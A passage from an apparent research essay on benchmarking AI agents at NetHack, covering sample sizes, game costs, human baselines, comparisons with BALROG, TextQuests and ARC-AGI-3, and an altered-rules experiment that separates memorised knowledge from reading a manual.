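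Smaller differences need many more games.

| Win rates to tell apart | Games per agent |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 40 |
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
| 1% and 3% | 765 |

BALROG's standard errors for the *NetHack Learning Environment* are based on only five games. In five games, an agent that wins 30% of the time has a 17% chance of winning none, and one that wins 10% of the time has a 59% chance.

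The manual experiment needs more games than a comparison of two agents, because D combines the random variation of four groups. For the invented scores above, the calculation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.64 × 0.36 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.61 × 0.39) / 0.22² ≈ 151.6

That means 152 games per group, or 608 in total. With only 65 games per group, a measured D of 22 points would have a 95% interval from about −2 to 46, so the researcher couldn't rule out that the manual made no difference to the loss.

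### What the games would cost

Published costs for other long games give a rough idea of what a full NetHack game would cost. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast had GPT-6 Astra play through *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game. It made 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571.18 at standard prices, though a $200 subscription covered them. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* gives an estimated token cost of $520 for the Minecraft run.

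The *Portal* run cost about 17 cents per call. If a NetHack agent averaged ten turns per call, a game of 37,140 turns would take 3,714 calls and cost about $636, similar to the other two figures. Ten turns per call is an assumption, and the price of a call varies with the model and context length.

| Experiment | Games | At $4.35 per game | At $520 per game | At $571 per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
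| Two agents, 65 games each | 130 | $566 | $67,600 | $74,200 |
| Manual experiment, 152 games per group | 608 | $2,645 | $316,000 | $347,000 |

Cupiał and colleagues estimated the $4.35 average for models that played with single commands and rarely got past the first level. An agent that could sometimes win would cost far more per game, but probably less than the highest estimate, because most of its games would still end early.

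### Human baselines

The existing record of human play is a poor baseline because players could choose their characters, read anything they liked and quit games they had lost interest in. A fair baseline needs people who play with the same seeds, assigned characters and action limit as the agent. If the agent can keep files, people should be allowed to take notes. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so it says that results from agents with such tools reflect the model and its tools together.

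The protocol needs both spoiled and unspoiled players, because they answer different questions.

| Human player | Closest condition for a language model |
|---|---|
| Has read spoilers and plays from memory | standard rules, no manual |
| Has read spoilers and can consult a manual | standard rules, with manual |
| Has read spoilers and plays altered rules from memory | altered rules, no manual |
| Has read nothing about NetHack | none |

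A language model that has read the wiki isn't comparable to a beginner, even if it has never played. Unspoiled players are still useful because they show how much a person can discover within a given number of games. They are a better match for an agent trained by reward alone, though unlike the agent they can read and know what a door is. If the rules are altered, an experienced player and a language model are in much the same position, since both know only the old rules.

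Unspoiled players may be hard to find. In the NetHackWiki forum post *YAFAP*, a player describes discovering the game in September 2024 through an online question about which corpses are safe to eat, and so had seen a spoiler before ever playing. Researchers would have to ask volunteers what they have read and give them a short quiz, preferably after the games so that the questions don't become spoilers.

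Testing people on complete games is also expensive. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. If a serious game of NetHack takes 20 hours, it would cost about $1,530 at the same hourly rate, and 65 games would cost roughly $100,000. Küttler and colleagues say that a winning game can take several days.

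Testing people on short situations costs less. Twenty people who each attempted nine situations in one session would produce 180 results for at most $3,200. Volunteers from public servers could provide some complete games, but they would probably be more experienced than the average player, so their results shouldn't be used to represent people in general.

### How existing protocols compare

The Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* (2025) is a useful comparison because it strictly limits outside help. It tests language models on 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. These games can take people more than 30 hours and require hundreds of precise actions. The model can't use external tools and has to solve problems by trial and error within a single session.

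| Control | NLE rules, Küttler and colleagues | *BALROG* | *TextQuests*, Center for AI Safety | ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | trained agents | models, or strategies for using them | language models | models, with two labelled harnesses |
| Outside knowledge | no limits in training | no training on the task by default | no external tools | unfamiliar games without instructions |
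| Harness | free, but actions and hard-coded sequences declared | common prompt, and 16 observations by default | no external tools | the same for all, or the provider's own |
| New situations | unseen seeds | several seeds | 25 published games | semi-private games |
| Characters | declared, and random for the final goal | assigned | set by each game | set by each game |
| Budget | no limit at test time | one action per call | one session | actions affect the score, and costs published |
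| Number of games | 1,000 | 5 for NetHack | 25 | a fixed set |
| Human comparison | a streak of 61 wins | human win rates built into the score | playing time | about 500 members of the public |

The NLE rules are strongest on the number of games and new dungeons. To compare language models, they would also need a limit on spending and a rule about what agents may read. *BALROG* is better at separating the model from the strategy around it, but five games are too few to rank most models at NetHack.

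*TextQuests* bans tools, which prevents a model from looking up a solution but not from remembering one. Infocom's puzzles are the same every time, and players have had about four decades to publish answers. A model might therefore recall the exact commands that solve a puzzle, which it cannot do for a NetHack dungeon it has never seen.

ARC-AGI-3 has the best protection against recall and the most systematic human baseline. It doesn't test whether an agent can use a large body of written rules, since players get no instructions. None of the four compares agents' performance under standard and altered rules, with and without an accurate manual.

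### Objections

The manual experiment doesn't ban written knowledge, since half of its games include a manual. This answers the objection that using written knowledge is a real skill and a test without it is unrealistic. The experiment also tests reading more cleanly than ordinary NetHack does. A model that follows a standard rule may have looked it up or remembered it, but a model that consistently follows the altered rules from the start probably learned them from the manual.

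Nobody can remove what a model learned in training, and telling it to forget the wiki would achieve little. Altering the rules makes part of that knowledge useless without removing it. The rest stays useful, so D measures only how much the agent depends on knowing the rules that changed. An experiment that alters 20 rules gives little evidence about how much the agent depends on knowing hundreds of others.

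The altered rules also have to stay out of future training data. *PRO-LONG* acknowledges that two of the models it tested were released after ARC-AGI-3, which may have given them an advantage. In NetHack, complete logs would reveal the altered rules, so the organiser should publish the logs only after the test and draw new rules for the next one.

Cost is the most serious practical objection, since few research groups can spend $300,000 on one experiment. They can begin with short situations in an edited version of NetHack. Suppose that under standard rules an agent handles 50% of the situations correctly without a manual and 55% with one, and that under altered rules it handles 15% without the manual and 50% with it. D is then 30 points, and the sample-size formula gives 77 situations per group, or 308 across the four groups. At 30 calls per situation and 17 cents per call, the experiment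 would cost about $1,570.

Short situations can show whether an agent knows a rule, can discover it, and can follow it when it is written down. They can't show whether the agent would remember a rule for thousands of turns or prepare for a danger long before it appears. A team could test short situations first, then reserve full games for the agents and rules that gave the clearest results.
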